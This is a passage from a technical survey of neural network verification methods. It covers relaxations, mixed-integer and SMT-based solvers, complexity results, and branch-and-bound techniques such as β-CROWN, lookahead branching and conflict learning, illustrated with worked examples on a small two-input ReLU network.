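| Full semidefinite relaxation | 53% (0.3 h) | too slow |
| Upper limit from attacks | 54% | 72.5% |

The barrier is clear on the small network, where the best possible use of the triangle constraints proves 9% of images robust, while the full semidefinite relaxation proves almost every image that survives the attack. The result on the large network partly reflects the choice of networks, which the researchers had retrained to limit the effects of small input changes. On that network, a crude estimate, found by multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a change, already proves 47.5% of images robust in about a second. The experiments also do not show an advantage for the box-shaped regions that most benchmarks use.

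### Doubly non-negative relaxations

The semidefinite relaxation can assign a negative value to a product of two quantities that are never negative. In the solution that gives 2.414, the product (h1 − z1)·(1 + x2) is −0.29. A doubly non-negative relaxation prevents this by requiring every such entry of the matrix to be at least 0. In *(DNN)^2*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) compare the two relaxations on the same pair of ReLU neurons and find that the added constraints give a strictly smaller set of possible outputs.

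The exact problem has a similar form. It requires the matrix to equal B·Bᵀ for some matrix B with no negative entries, and even checking this condition is NP-hard. Among standard relaxations that keep the sign constraints, the doubly non-negative version takes the least computation, but the usual solvers handle it only for small networks. Zhang and colleagues replace the full matrix with Y·Yᵀ, where Y has only two columns, so the number of variables grows linearly with the number of neurons instead of quadratically.

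This shortcut can make the bound unsound. The smaller problem is not convex, so a solver can stop at a local minimum above the global minimum, and the reported "lower bound" could be too high. The method therefore needs a certificate that the solution is globally optimal, in the form of another matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Many candidate matrices exist for a given solution, and the one the solver returns may have a negative eigenvalue even when the solution is optimal. The researchers therefore search for the candidate whose smallest eigenvalue is largest.

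On networks with random weights between −1 and 1, two inputs, one hidden layer of 10 neurons and one output, the method matched the exact optimum in 95% of queries. Further tests varied the width and depth, with 100 random networks per configuration. The doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two cases, and the two-column method found the relaxation's optimum in 84 to 100% of cases, depending on the configuration. No wrong solution was certified, but in 0.075% of queries the certificate failed to confirm a correct one because the search ran out of time.

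Zhang and colleagues timed the solvers on toy networks with k hidden layers of k neurons and a single input point. The standard solver's time grew roughly with the cube of the problem size, and it ran out of memory at k = 11, or 121 hidden neurons. The two-column method was slower on the smallest networks but scaled much better. These times exclude computing the certificate, which still requires solving a semidefinite problem as large as the original. Until that step takes less computation, the method cannot prove bounds for larger networks. It is also an open question whether the relaxation stays as tight on large, trained networks.

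## What does an exact answer require?

A relaxation includes values that an unstable ReLU never produces, so the bounds can stay too loose no matter how carefully a verifier tunes them. An exact method has to exclude those values. For ReLU networks, this takes one extra binary variable per unstable neuron to record whether the neuron is on (returning z) or off (returning 0).

### One switch per unstable neuron

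For a neuron with limits l < 0 < u, these constraints allow exactly the points on the graph of ReLU:

```
h ≥ z                    h ≥ 0
h ≤ z - l·(1 - a)        h ≤ u·a            a = 0 or 1
```

If a = 1, the two constraints on the left force h = z, and h ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. If a = 0, the two on the right force h = 0, and h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. A problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers is called a mixed-integer linear program.

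In the two-input network, both weighted sums lie between −2 and 2, so the upper constraints become h ≤ z + 2(1 − a) and h ≤ 2a. Once both switches have a value, only an ordinary linear program remains. There are four cases:

| a1 | a2 | Inputs in this case | h1 + h2 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2, wherever x1 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
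| 0 | 1 | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| 0 | 0 | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum of h1 + h2 is therefore exactly 2.

With k unstable neurons there are up to 2^k cases. Solvers use branch and bound to avoid listing them all, starting from a relaxation where each switch can take any value from 0 to 1. Adding the two upper constraints eliminates a and gives 2h ≤ z + 2, the upper line of the ReLU triangle. The first bound on h1 + h2 is therefore 3 again, reached at the input (1, 0) with both switches at 0.75, so the improvement from 3 to 2 comes entirely from requiring each switch to be 0 or 1.

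A neuron needs no switch if its input cannot change sign. Fast bounding methods help exact solvers too, because tighter bounds leave fewer neurons that need a switch and give the solver a tighter starting relaxation.

### Three solvers from 2017

Lomuscio and Maganti used this kind of encoding for every layer and added linear constraints on the inputs and the forbidden outputs. They proved that the network can reach a forbidden output exactly when the combined system has a solution. They call this system a linear program, but the switches make it a mixed-integer linear program, which is generally much harder to solve.

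Their encoding uses one "sufficiently large" constant M in place of the separate limits −l and u. If M is too small, the encoding excludes values the network can produce. In the small network, M = 0.5 would cap h1 + h2 at 1, so a solver would wrongly report that the sum cannot reach 1.5. Too large an M makes the starting relaxation nearly useless. With M = 100, fractional switches allow h1 + h2 to reach 101.

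One of their queries exposed a fault in the cart-and-pole controller. Near the left end of the track, pushing right should score at least 10 points more than pushing left. In under a second, the solver found a state where the controller breaks this rule, with the cart moving left and the pole leaning very slightly right. According to Lomuscio and Maganti, the controller pushes in the wrong direction there.

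Solving time depended on more than the number of switches. One query about a controller for a jointed pendulum had 173 switches and took 3.3 seconds, while another had 192 and took 47 seconds. A text classifier with 526 switches took 40 seconds, but the researchers searched for an output they already knew to be reachable, so the solver never had to prove that no solution exists.

The other two solvers build on satisfiability solving. A satisfiability (SAT) solver looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, and a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines this search with a solver for arithmetic. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) added a linear approximation of the whole network to such a search. Its tool, Planet, uses the approximation to work out which neurons must be on or off.

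The small network shows how this saves work. Suppose we ask whether h1 + h2 can reach 2.6. If the first neuron is off, the sum equals h2, which is at most 2, so the first neuron must be on. By the same argument, the second must be on too. With both on, the sum is 2·x1, which is also at most 2, so no solution exists. The solver needed no trial and error because it could deduce the state of each switch.

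Katz and colleagues instead changed the arithmetic solver. Their tool, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs that repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex stores each ReLU as two variables, z and h, and lets them disagree temporarily. For example, take a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between 0 and 1, and ask whether the output can be at least 0.5. The search starts with every variable at 0 and proceeds as follows:

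1. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal h1 + h2, so it raises h1 to 0.5.
3. Now h1 = 0.5 but z1 = 0, which violates the ReLU, so it raises z1 to 0.5.
4. Since z1 = x, it sets x to 0.5, which makes z2 = −0.5. This agrees with h2 = 0, so x = 0.5 is a solution.

Reluplex found the solution without trying "on" and "off" separately for either neuron. It splits a ReLU into these two cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues observed that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to fix all the others, because each split tightens the limits of other neurons.

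They compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs, solved three within a second each and timed out on the rest. Two of the four SMT solvers solved two queries each, and the other two solved none. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison measures how fast each tool finds a solution and gives little evidence about how fast it proves that none exists. Lomuscio and Maganti, who also used Gurobi, judged their own encoding much more efficient than the one in this comparison, but could not test the two approaches on the same networks because the data were not yet public.

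Mixed-integer programming is still used. *Advances in Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* combines it with branching rules designed for neural networks. Other verifiers use only its cutting planes, though *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2024) reports that cuts generated by a general mixed-integer solver were effective only for small networks.

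### How a logical formula becomes a network

All three solvers can take exponential time in the worst case. This is hard to avoid because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would give a fast algorithm for all of them.

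The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can evaluate such a formula:

```
not p               1 - p
p or q or r         1 - ReLU(1 - (p + q + r))
all n clauses       the n clause outputs add up to n
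```

The ReLU ensures that a clause outputs 1 whether one, two or three of its terms are true. Suppose a formula has two clauses, "p or q or r" and "not p or q or r". With p = 1 and q = r = 0, the first outputs 1 and the second 0, so the sum is 1 and the formula is false. With q = 1, both output 1 and the sum is 2. The sum can therefore reach n exactly when the formula has a solution.

This works only if every input is 0 or 1, while an input region is normally a box that also contains the values in between. At the input where every variable equals 1/2, the terms in each clause add up to 1.5, so the network would accept every formula, including those with no solution. Katz and colleagues therefore compute the following for each input, where ε is a small positive number:

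```
ReLU(ε - x) + ReLU(x - 1 + ε)
```

The printed proof requires the result to lie between 0 and ε, but every x from 0 to 1 satisfies that condition. Requiring the result to equal ε repairs the proof, since only x = 0 and x = 1 achieve that. The theorem is not in doubt, and NP-hardness holds even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

NP-completeness also requires that a computer can check a claimed violation quickly. Running the network on the violating input might be slow, because that input might need very many digits to write down. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, instead uses a list of which neurons are on and off, together with the output requirement that fails. Fixing these leaves a linear program that a computer can solve quickly.

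No similarly short proof is known for showing that a property holds. One list of switch settings can establish a violation, but a proof that the property holds has to rule out violations under every possible list. If the complexity classes NP and coNP differ, as most researchers expect, some true properties of ReLU networks have no short proof.

Wurm also shows where the argument fails. If a network's activations return their inputs unchanged, verifying it takes only one linear program or a few of them. If the limit is on the Euclidean size of the input change rather than on the change to each input, the remaining problem has a quadratic constraint and is no longer a linear program. If the activations involve the exponential function, even deciding which of two scores is larger at a single input may be difficult. Exact verification can then be as hard as Tarski's exponential function problem,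 a question in logic that may have no algorithm.

### Narrow networks and repeated networks

Verification is hard even for narrow networks. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks with four neurons per layer, provided that the number of layers can grow.

Verification is also NP-complete for networks with six neurons per layer that use sigmoid, tanh, GELU, Swish or most other common activations. This holds even with a tolerance δ, which is included to avoid the difficulties of exact arithmetic. The answer must be "yes" if some output comes within δ of the forbidden set, and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. Either answer is allowed for cases in between.

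Their main results concern a network that repeatedly receives its own output as input, as happens when a controller acts on a system step after step. The difficulty then depends on the limit on the number of steps:

- If the limit is about the size of the problem description, the question is NP-complete, as for a single network.
- If the description gives the limit as an ordinary number, the question is NEXP-complete, and even checking a solution can take exponential time. A limit of a million steps takes only seven digits to write, but unrolling the loop takes a million copies of the network.
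- If there is no limit, no algorithm can answer every case.

The last result holds because the repeated network can simulate any computer program. It stores the computer's memory as the base-4 digits of a number, using the digit 1 for a 0 bit and the digit 3 for a 1 bit. The bits 0, 1 become 1/4 + 3/16 = 0.4375. Multiplying by 4 gives 1.75, from which the network extracts the digit 1 and keeps 0.75, the code for the remaining bit. Using only the digits 1 and 3 leaves a gap between numbers whose first bit is 0 and those whose first bit is 1, so a continuous function such as a ReLU network can tell them apart.

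An input box also contains numbers with the digit 0 or 2, which encode nothing. Bournez and colleagues use the fourth neuron to record whether the network has ever read such a digit. Once this neuron's value rises above 0, it never returns to 0. An output is forbidden only if this value is still 0, so meaningless inputs cannot produce false violations.

### What hardness implies for trained networks

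Unless P = NP, no verifier can settle every query about ReLU networks in polynomial time. Every sound tool must therefore sometimes take very long or answer "unknown". One cannot infer from this how long a particular query takes, because the hardness proofs use networks built to encode logical formulas or computer programs, which training does not aim to produce.

Reluplex needed far fewer splits on the ACAS Xu networks than the worst case. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which allow about 10^90 combinations of on and off. Reluplex proved property 1 on 41 networks with about 1.5 million splits in total, or an average of about 37,000 per network.

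Verification time also depends heavily on the size of the input region. Katz and colleagues tested the robustness of one ACAS Xu network around several inputs. For one of them, the proof took 6 seconds at a distance of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, and 14,560 seconds at 0.1. A larger region leaves more neurons unstable, so the same network can be easy or hard to verify depending on the property.

The number of unstable neurons is a better guide to the difficulty of exact verification than the total number of neurons. A network with 10,000 neurons of which 10 are unstable needs at most 1,024 linear programs, while one with 100 unstable neurons could need about 10^30. Bournez and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how solvers behave on trained networks, and they list the role of the number of unstable neurons as an open question.

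### Networks as nonlinear equations

Another approach avoids switches by treating the network as a system of nonlinear equations. Dávid Tollner and colleagues proposed it for two-class networks in 2022, and *A numerical verification method for multi-class feed-forward neural networks* (Grimm, Tollner and colleagues, 2024) extended it to several classes. Each neuron contributes one equation for its weighted sum and one for its activation, and the input region limits the inputs. A numerical solver then searches for the smallest and largest values of each class's score.

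Since such solvers usually follow slopes, the method calls for an activation with a continuous derivative. For networks trained with ReLU, the researchers replace it after training with a function they call mReLU:

```
mReLU(x) = (√(x²) + x)/2
```

The paper describes mReLU as a continuously differentiable approximation, but √(x²) equals |x|, so mReLU is exactly ReLU. It returns 3 for x = 3 and 0 for x = −3, and its slope still jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. Replacing ReLU with mReLU adds no error, but it doesn't smooth the function either. Adding a small constant c under the root would remove the corner but introduce an error of up to √c/2 per neuron.

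Swish has a continuous derivative, and the Swish networks use Swish as their activation from the start of training. The equations therefore describe the trained network itself in both versions. Grimm and colleagues present this as an advantage over methods that analyse a simplified model. They also stress that the activation need not be piecewise linear or always increasing.

The method omits softmax and compares the scores directly. If the smallest score of one class is at least as large as the largest score of every other class, the network predicts that class throughout the region. A class can be ruled out if its largest score is below the smallest score of some other class. Both comparisons lose precision because they bound the two scores separately instead of bounding the difference between them.

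Grimm and colleagues also tried networks with a single sigmoid output, whose range is divided into equal bands, one per class. With five classes, an output up to 0.2 means class 0, one above 0.2 and up to 0.4 means class 1, and so on. This takes one minimisation and one maximisation in total. But the output is continuous, so it cannot move from the first band to the third without passing through the second. This design therefore suits ordered classes, such as levels of braking, better than unrelated ones.

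The test networks were very small. One had two inputs and two hidden layers of 20 Swish neurons, and it sorted artificial data into three classes. In the chosen region, the lowest score found for the expected class was 1.434 and the highest for any other class was 1.373, so the method reported success.

For a similar network that classifies iris flowers, the solver gave limits of minus and plus infinity for two of the three classes. This was a failure of the solver, because a Swish network with finite weights cannot produce infinite scores from a bounded region. Interval arithmetic would give finite limits directly. Grimm and colleagues concluded that they could not verify the network and suggested that it may not generalise safely, but the infinite limits are not evidence about the network.

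The third test was an emergency braking assistant with two inputs, speed and distance, and five classes from "do nothing" to "crash". The networks had 53 and 61 trainable parameters. In one input region where the correct class was "do nothing" (class 0), the sigmoid network's output ranged from 0.119 to 0.145, inside the band for that class. In the softmax network, the lowest score for class 0 was 49.3 and the highest for class 1 was 58.4, so comparing them could not prove that class 0 always scored higher.

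The researchers then divided the distance range into three parts, and class 0 led in each. If those limits are correct, class 0 leads class 1 by at least 0.7 throughout the original region, so minimising the difference between the two scores would have settled this comparison without dividing the range.

### Local optima and false proofs

A solver that follows slopes stops when no small step improves the result, so it may stop at a local optimum when better values exist elsewhere. The method depends on a guarantee that the solver's optima are global, but Grimm and colleagues neither give one nor name the solver.

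In the two-input network, a solver can miss the true maximum. Suppose it maximises h1 + h2 starting from the input (−0.5, 0). Both neurons are off at and around that point, so every slope is 0 and the solver stops and returns a maximum of 0. This flat area covers a quarter of the input region. If A's score were 1.5 instead of 2.6, the result would appear to prove that B can never win, although B scores 2 at the input (1, 0).

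This can happen even with a smooth activation. On the interval from −4 to 1, Swish reaches its maximum of 0.731 at z = 1. But it falls as z rises from −4 to about −1.28, so a solver that starts at −2 moves left and stops at −4, where the value is −0.072.

A local optimum is the output for some real input, so it can reveal a genuine violation. A proof needs an upper bound on the true maximum, but a local search gives only a lower bound. In the method of Grimm and colleagues, a local search can overestimate the lowest score of the expected class and underestimate the highest scores of its rivals, and both errors make a false proof more likely.

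Their negative results also need care. In another region of the braking test, the researchers treated class 0 as a possible prediction because its highest score was above the lowest score of every other class. But these extremes can occur at different inputs, so the overlap doesn't show that the network ever predicts class 0. The result should be "unknown" unless the solver finds an input for which it does.

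The properties reported as proved may well hold, since the networks are tiny, but they need confirmation from a method whose bounds are guaranteed to contain every possible score. For networks with ReLU or mReLU, the mixed-integer encoding can provide this confirmation. For curved activations, the solver iSAT, described in *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (2022), combines a search over cases with interval arithmetic, which narrows the range of each variable without losing any solution. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* proposes a similar use of intervals, partly to guard against rounding errors.

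Such guarantees require a lot of computation. Ehlers cites an earlier experiment in which an extended version of iSAT already had difficulty with a pendulum controller of 26 neurons. The general theory that iSAT handles is also undecidable, so no solver can decide every problem in it.

A verifier can still use local search to find counterexamples. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2020), gradient descent starts from the spurious counterexamples that a linear relaxation produces and searches for real ones, while the proofs come from bounds on the network. The paper's tool, VeriNet, is sound and complete for ReLU networks, but sound and not complete for sigmoid and tanh networks.

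## How does splitting the problem turn loose bounds into a verdict?

Fast bounds often leave a property undecided, while an exact encoding can take a solver too long. Branch and bound combines the two by splitting an undecided problem into smaller ones, bounding each with a fast method, and splitting again only where the bound is still too loose. Splitting works because relaxations become tighter as the input region shrinks, and because a ReLU neuron whose input has a known sign needs no relaxation.

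### The loop

The search keeps a list of open subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem:

1. Look for a counterexample. If an input in the region violates the property when run through the network, stop with "violated".
2. Take a subproblem from the list and compute a lower bound on the margin.
3. If the bound is positive, this subproblem needs no further work.
4. Otherwise, split it into parts that together cover it, and add them to the list.
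5. Repeat until the list is empty, which proves the property, or until time runs out, which gives "unknown".

VeriNet, the verifier of Henriksen and Lomuscio, combines these steps. It first computes linear bounds on the outputs. For each wrong class, it then uses a linear program to look for an input at which the bounds allow that class to outscore the correct one. If no such input exists for any wrong class, the property holds. Otherwise, VeriNet runs the network on the inputs it found, and if none is a real counterexample, it starts a gradient search from them. It splits a neuron only if that search fails. Once it rules out a wrong class in a subproblem, it ignores that class when it splits the subproblem further.

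The gradient search disproves most false properties before any splitting. On three fully connected MNIST networks, VeriNet found each of the 453 known violations in under a second and needed to split for only one. Neurify, an earlier verifier without such a search, ran for an hour on several of these cases without an answer. For true properties that needed splitting, VeriNet was usually about ten times as fast as Neurify.

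### Halving the inputs

The simplest split cuts the range of one input in half. In the two-input network, interval arithmetic gives h1 + h2 an upper limit of 2·(upper limit of x1) + (width of x2's range). Halving x2 twice is enough:

| Range of x2 | Boxes | Limit on h1 + h2 | Margin at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole range, width 2 | 1 | 4 | −1.4 |
| Halves, width 1 | 2 | 3 | −0.4 |
| Quarters, width 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

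The proof uses seven boxes, including the original. Halving x1 first would not help, because the bound for the half with x1 between 0 and 1 would still be −1.4.

With the linear bounds from backward substitution, the proof takes five boxes if the verifier halves x1 first. The margin is at least 1.27 for x1 between −1 and 0. For x1 between 0 and 1, the lower bound is −0.07, slightly too low for a proof, but halving that range again gives bounds of 0.8 and 0.2. If the verifier halves x2 first, the bound stays at −0.07 on both halves and the proof takes seven boxes.

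In *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018) halve an input box only if its output intervals overlap the forbidden outputs. This saves a lot of work compared with an earlier method that cut the whole input region into boxes of equal size. On a random network with two inputs and five hidden layers of 10 neurons each, the guided method needed 4,095 boxes and 21 seconds, while the earlier method needed 111,556 boxes and 294 seconds. On a network that models a robotic arm, the guided method needed 15 boxes instead of 729.

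Xiang and colleagues also proved that the excess width of the interval bounds is at most a constant times the width of the box. Any property that holds with some margin can therefore be proved by using small enough boxes. But their algorithm does not include a search for counterexamples, so it cannot report a violation. If a box shrinks below a set width and the property is still unproven, the algorithm returns "uncertain".

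The number of inputs limits this approach. In another test, nine pixels in the corner of a 20-by-20 digit image could vary, and the proof took 512 bisections, about as many as it takes to halve each of the nine ranges once. Halving the ranges of all 400 pixels once would produce 2^400 boxes, or roughly 10^120.

### Splitting the neurons

A verifier can instead split on the sign of an unstable neuron's weighted sum. In the two-input network, this gives the following proof:

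```
z1 ≤ 0:   h1 = 0,   h2 ≤ 0.5·z2 + 1         margin ≥  0.6   proved
z1 ≥ 0:   h1 = z1,  h2 ≤ 0.5·z2 + 1         margin ≥ -0.4   split z2
    z2 ≤ 0:   h1 + h2 = z1                  margin ≥  0.6   proved
    z2 ≥ 0:   h1 + h2 = z1 + z2 = 2·x1      margin ≥  0.6   proved
```

The first split settles one side, but the bound on the other side is still −0.4, the same as for the whole problem. The relaxation of h2 still allows h2 = 1 at the input (1, 1), where the network returns 0. Splitting z2 removes that error. The proof ends with three cases, each with a bound equal to its true minimum.

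Input splits suit networks with few inputs, because one split tightens the bounds of many neurons. The ACAS Xu networks, which ReluVal settled quickly by halving input ranges, have only five inputs. Neuron splits suit image networks, where halving the range of one pixel among hundreds barely tightens the bounds. They work best when few neurons are unstable.

*BernBRS* estimates the benefit of splitting an input's interval and of splitting a neuron's, then picks the better split. For a curved activation, the gap between the bounding lines shrinks roughly with the square of the interval's width, so halving a neuron's interval removes about three quarters of the looseness that neuron causes. If all d inputs contribute equally, halving one input's interval narrows every neuron's interval by a fraction 1/(2d). With 5 inputs, this removes 19% of the total looseness, so splitting a neuron is better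 if that neuron causes more than about 25% of the total. With 784 inputs, halving one input's interval removes only 0.13%, and the threshold drops to about 0.17%.

### Cutting the input region along a neuron

Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, show that halving input ranges can fail to prove a property even when a network has only two inputs. Their example computes the larger of x and y as x + ReLU(y − x), with both inputs between 0 and 1, and the property is that the output never exceeds 1. However often the verifier halves the range of x, the box next to x = 1 contains inputs on both sides of the line y = x, so the neuron stays unstable. After ten halvings, the upper bound for that box is about 1.001, and it never reaches 1. Splitting on the sign of y − x proves the property with one split, because the output is y on one side and x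 on the other.

Their tool, DCut, makes such cuts in the input region. In deeper layers, a neuron's weighted sum is not a linear function of the inputs, so DCut uses the neuron's linear bounds to divide the region into three parts: one where the lower bound is at least 0 and the neuron is certainly on, one where the upper bound is at most 0 and the neuron is certainly off, and one for the remaining inputs. It then rotates the coordinates so that the cut becomes a side of a box and it can run ordinary bound propagation on each part.

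On ACAS Xu, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.5% of cases. In one of them, DCut finished after proving 64 parts, while ReluVal needed 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.6% of cases, because each of its cuts requires solving linear programs, while ReluVal's halvings require none. These linear programs have only the inputs as variables. DCut is also not guaranteed to finish.

### Using the split in the bounds

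Assuming that a neuron is off sets its output to 0 and restricts the inputs to those with z ≤ 0. Ordinary bound propagation uses the zero output but ignores the restriction on inputs, because it evaluates the final formula over the whole input box.

For example, suppose A's score in the small network were 0.5 − x1, and consider the case where both neurons are off. B then scores 0, so the margin is 0.5 − x1. Its minimum over the whole box is −0.5, at x1 = 1. But z1 + z2 = 2·x1, so z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 together imply x1 ≤ 0, and the true minimum in this case is 0.5.

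β-CROWN, the method introduced in *Beta-CROWN*, adds these constraints through multipliers, much as cutting planes enter backward substitution. For z ≤ 0 it adds β·z to the margin, and for z ≥ 0 it subtracts β·z, with β ≥ 0. Either term is at most 0 throughout the case, so any lower bound on the new expression is also a lower bound on the margin. In the example:

```
margin ≥ 0.5 - x1 + β·z1 + β·z2
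       = 0.5 + (2β - 1)·x1
```

With β = 0 the bound is −0.5, and with β = 1/2 it is exactly 0.5. The verifier tunes the multipliers and the slopes of the bounding lines together by gradient ascent. It needs no linear programming solver, and a graphics processor can handle many subproblems at once.

The multipliers also matter for completeness. Once every neuron has a fixed sign, the network is linear, but the inputs in the case may fill only a small part of the box, or none of it. With the best multipliers, the bound equals the true minimum over the case. If the case contains no inputs, the multipliers can raise the bound without limit, so the verifier can discard the case.

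### Curved activations

Splitting a ReLU at 0 removes its relaxation error, so the bounds can be exact once the verifier has split every unstable neuron. This is why Henriksen and Lomuscio could prove their method complete for ReLU networks. On a computer, rounding can still interfere. VeriNet has a separate verdict, "underflow", for runs that split every neuron without reaching an answer.

Splitting a sigmoid leaves two shorter curves that each still need a relaxation, so repeated splitting shrinks the area between the bounds towards 0 but never eliminates it. On the interval from −2 to 2, the best pair of lines encloses an area of about 0.22. Splitting at 0 only reduces the total to 0.16, while a second round of halving reduces it to 0.04.

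Repeated splitting can still prove a property that holds with some margin, as long as the verifier does not keep splitting the wrong neurons. Without a margin, it can fail. For example, sigmoid(x) + sigmoid(−x) equals 1 for every x. To prove that the sum never exceeds 1, a verifier would need bounds with no error, but bounding each sigmoid separately with straight lines leaves some error on any interval of positive width. A verifier can prove a similar identity for ReLU, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, with one split at 0.

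Where to split is also less obvious. VeriNet splits a sigmoid where its output is halfway between the outputs at the two ends of the interval. GenBaB, by Shi and colleagues, calculates splitting points in advance, looking for those that give the tightest relaxations on the two sides. It can split the input of any nonlinear operation in a network, including multiplication, which has two inputs. To choose which input to split, it estimates how much each split would improve the final bound, reusing linear bounds it has already computed.

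### Choosing the next split

After a poor split early in the search, the verifier has to repeat much of the same work in both halves. VeriNet scores each neuron by how much its relaxation error loosens the output bounds. BaBSR, a widely used rule, makes a similar quick estimate from the neuron's limits and the network's weights. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses BaBSR to shortlist splits, then tries each one and computes the resulting bounds before choosing.

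Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, extend this to two successive splits. Because this takes longer, they use it only near the start and then return to a faster rule. In the verifier Marabou, they score a split by the numbers a and b of other neurons whose sign becomes fixed in its two halves:

```
score = a·b / (a + b + 1)
```

A split that fixes 9 neurons on one side and 1 on the other scores 0.8, while one that fixes 5 on each side scores 2.3. The formula gives balanced splits a higher score because the verifier has to finish both halves.

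With BaBSR as the faster rule, lookahead raised the number of solved problems on one Marabou benchmark from 30 to 47 out of 235. That gain depended heavily on setting the depth parameter to 5; at 1, 4, 6 or 8, Marabou solved only 36. On the four MNIST networks, the number solved changed by between −1 and +9 out of 500. In α,β-CROWN, which already used FSB, lookahead solved only two more problems in total, but it sped up the proofs that needed splitting by an average of 15 to 24%. Lookahead is worth its overhead only on hard problems. It raised the time for one easy problem from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds and cut the time for a hard one from 538 to 66 seconds.

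*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents BMiner, a tool that saves time by not bounding every subproblem. Each further split usually raises the bound. In α,β-CROWN, the bound never fell along 97 to 99% of search paths on four of the five networks tested, and along 72% on the fifth. BMiner therefore fixes several neurons at once. If the bound rises from −8 to −6 after one split, it can estimate that a proof needs about four splits in total and jump to that depth. It then moves back or further along the path to find the first subproblem it can prove. A wrong estimate wastes time but does not affect soundness, because the final subproblems still have to cover the whole problem. Over 500 problems on the five networks, BMiner reduced average verification time by 17 to 30%.

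### Remembering what cannot happen

A verifier can also reuse the conflicts it finds while searching. A conflict is a combination of neuron signs that rules out a violation. In the small network, "first neuron off" is a conflict because B then scores at most 2. The verifier can therefore skip any subproblem in which that neuron is off.

Conflicts remain valid when the input region shrinks. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to reuse conflicts across related queries. For example, a verifier looking for the largest distance at which a network is robust tries many distances in turn, and each query can reuse the conflicts from all earlier queries with larger distances. A satisfiability solver checks each new subproblem against these conflicts and works out which other signs they force.

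On an MNIST network, the average time to find the robustness distance fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and the number of images finished in time rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. The gain was larger when the verifier repeatedly split a difficult input region, because each part inherits the conflicts found in the original region. For queries about a spacecraft docking controller, the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds. In a third test, which looked for the smallest set of pixels that determines a prediction, the sets were only about 0.5% smaller.

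*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) presents a method that looks for such facts before the search starts, instead of waiting for subproblems to fail. The method fixes each unstable neuron as on and then as off, and computes quick bounds each time. If one setting is impossible, the neuron must take the other. If a setting forces a second neuron on or off, the method records the implication. It also uses these implications to shorten conflicts. For example, if the search reaches a contradiction after fixing five neurons but two of them are enough to cause it, the shorter conflict applies to many more subproblems.

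Their results in Marabou, compared with a version that already learned conflicts from failed subproblems, were:

| Benchmark | Proved, before → after | Violated, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 99 → 124 | 24 → 24 |
| MNIST | 102 → 137 | 27 → 29 |
| SafeNLP (text classifiers) | 242 → 266 | 596 → 575 |

The search found fewer violations on SafeNLP, probably because it visited subproblems in a different order, which can delay reaching the one that contains a counterexample. In α,β-CROWN, the gain was only one to four more proofs per benchmark.

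If a neuron is on in both halves of a split, it must be on in the whole problem. The two lookahead papers disagree about whether this deduction is sound. Davis and Wu prove that combining the bounds from the two halves is sound. Davis and colleagues left the deduction out of α,β-CROWN as unsound because that tool's bounds can become looser after a split, but looser bounds are still valid, so the deduction holds there too.

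### Discarding inputs that are already safe

A bound that fails to prove the property for the whole region often proves it for part of the region. In the small network, backward substitution gives a margin of at least 0.6 − x1, which is positive when x1 < 0.6, so B can win only where x1 is between 0.6 and 1. On that smaller box, z1 and z2 lie between −0.4 and 2, and new linear bounds give a margin of at least 0.27, which proves the property without any split.

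Clip-and-Verify, a 2025 addition to α,β-CROWN, applies this idea throughout branch and bound. It uses linear constraints that the verifier has already computed, from both the output bounds and earlier splits, to cut safe or irrelevant parts off the input box. It can also use them to directly tighten the bounds on neurons inside the network. The calculation runs on graphics processors without a linear programming solver.

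CORA, a toolbox for reachability analysis, uses zonotopes to shrink the input set. The inputs and outputs share noise symbols, so a condition on the outputs also restricts the inputs. The zonotope for the small network gave h1 + h2 = 1 + β1 + 0.5·β3 + 0.5·β4, where β1 stands for x1. For this sum to reach 2.6, β1 must be at least 0.6 even when β3 and β4 are at their maximum of 1. The same condition requires β3 and β4 each to be at least 0.2, which also narrows the relaxations of the two neurons. CORA then computes a new enclosure for the smaller input set and repeats the process.

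### Backward reachable sets

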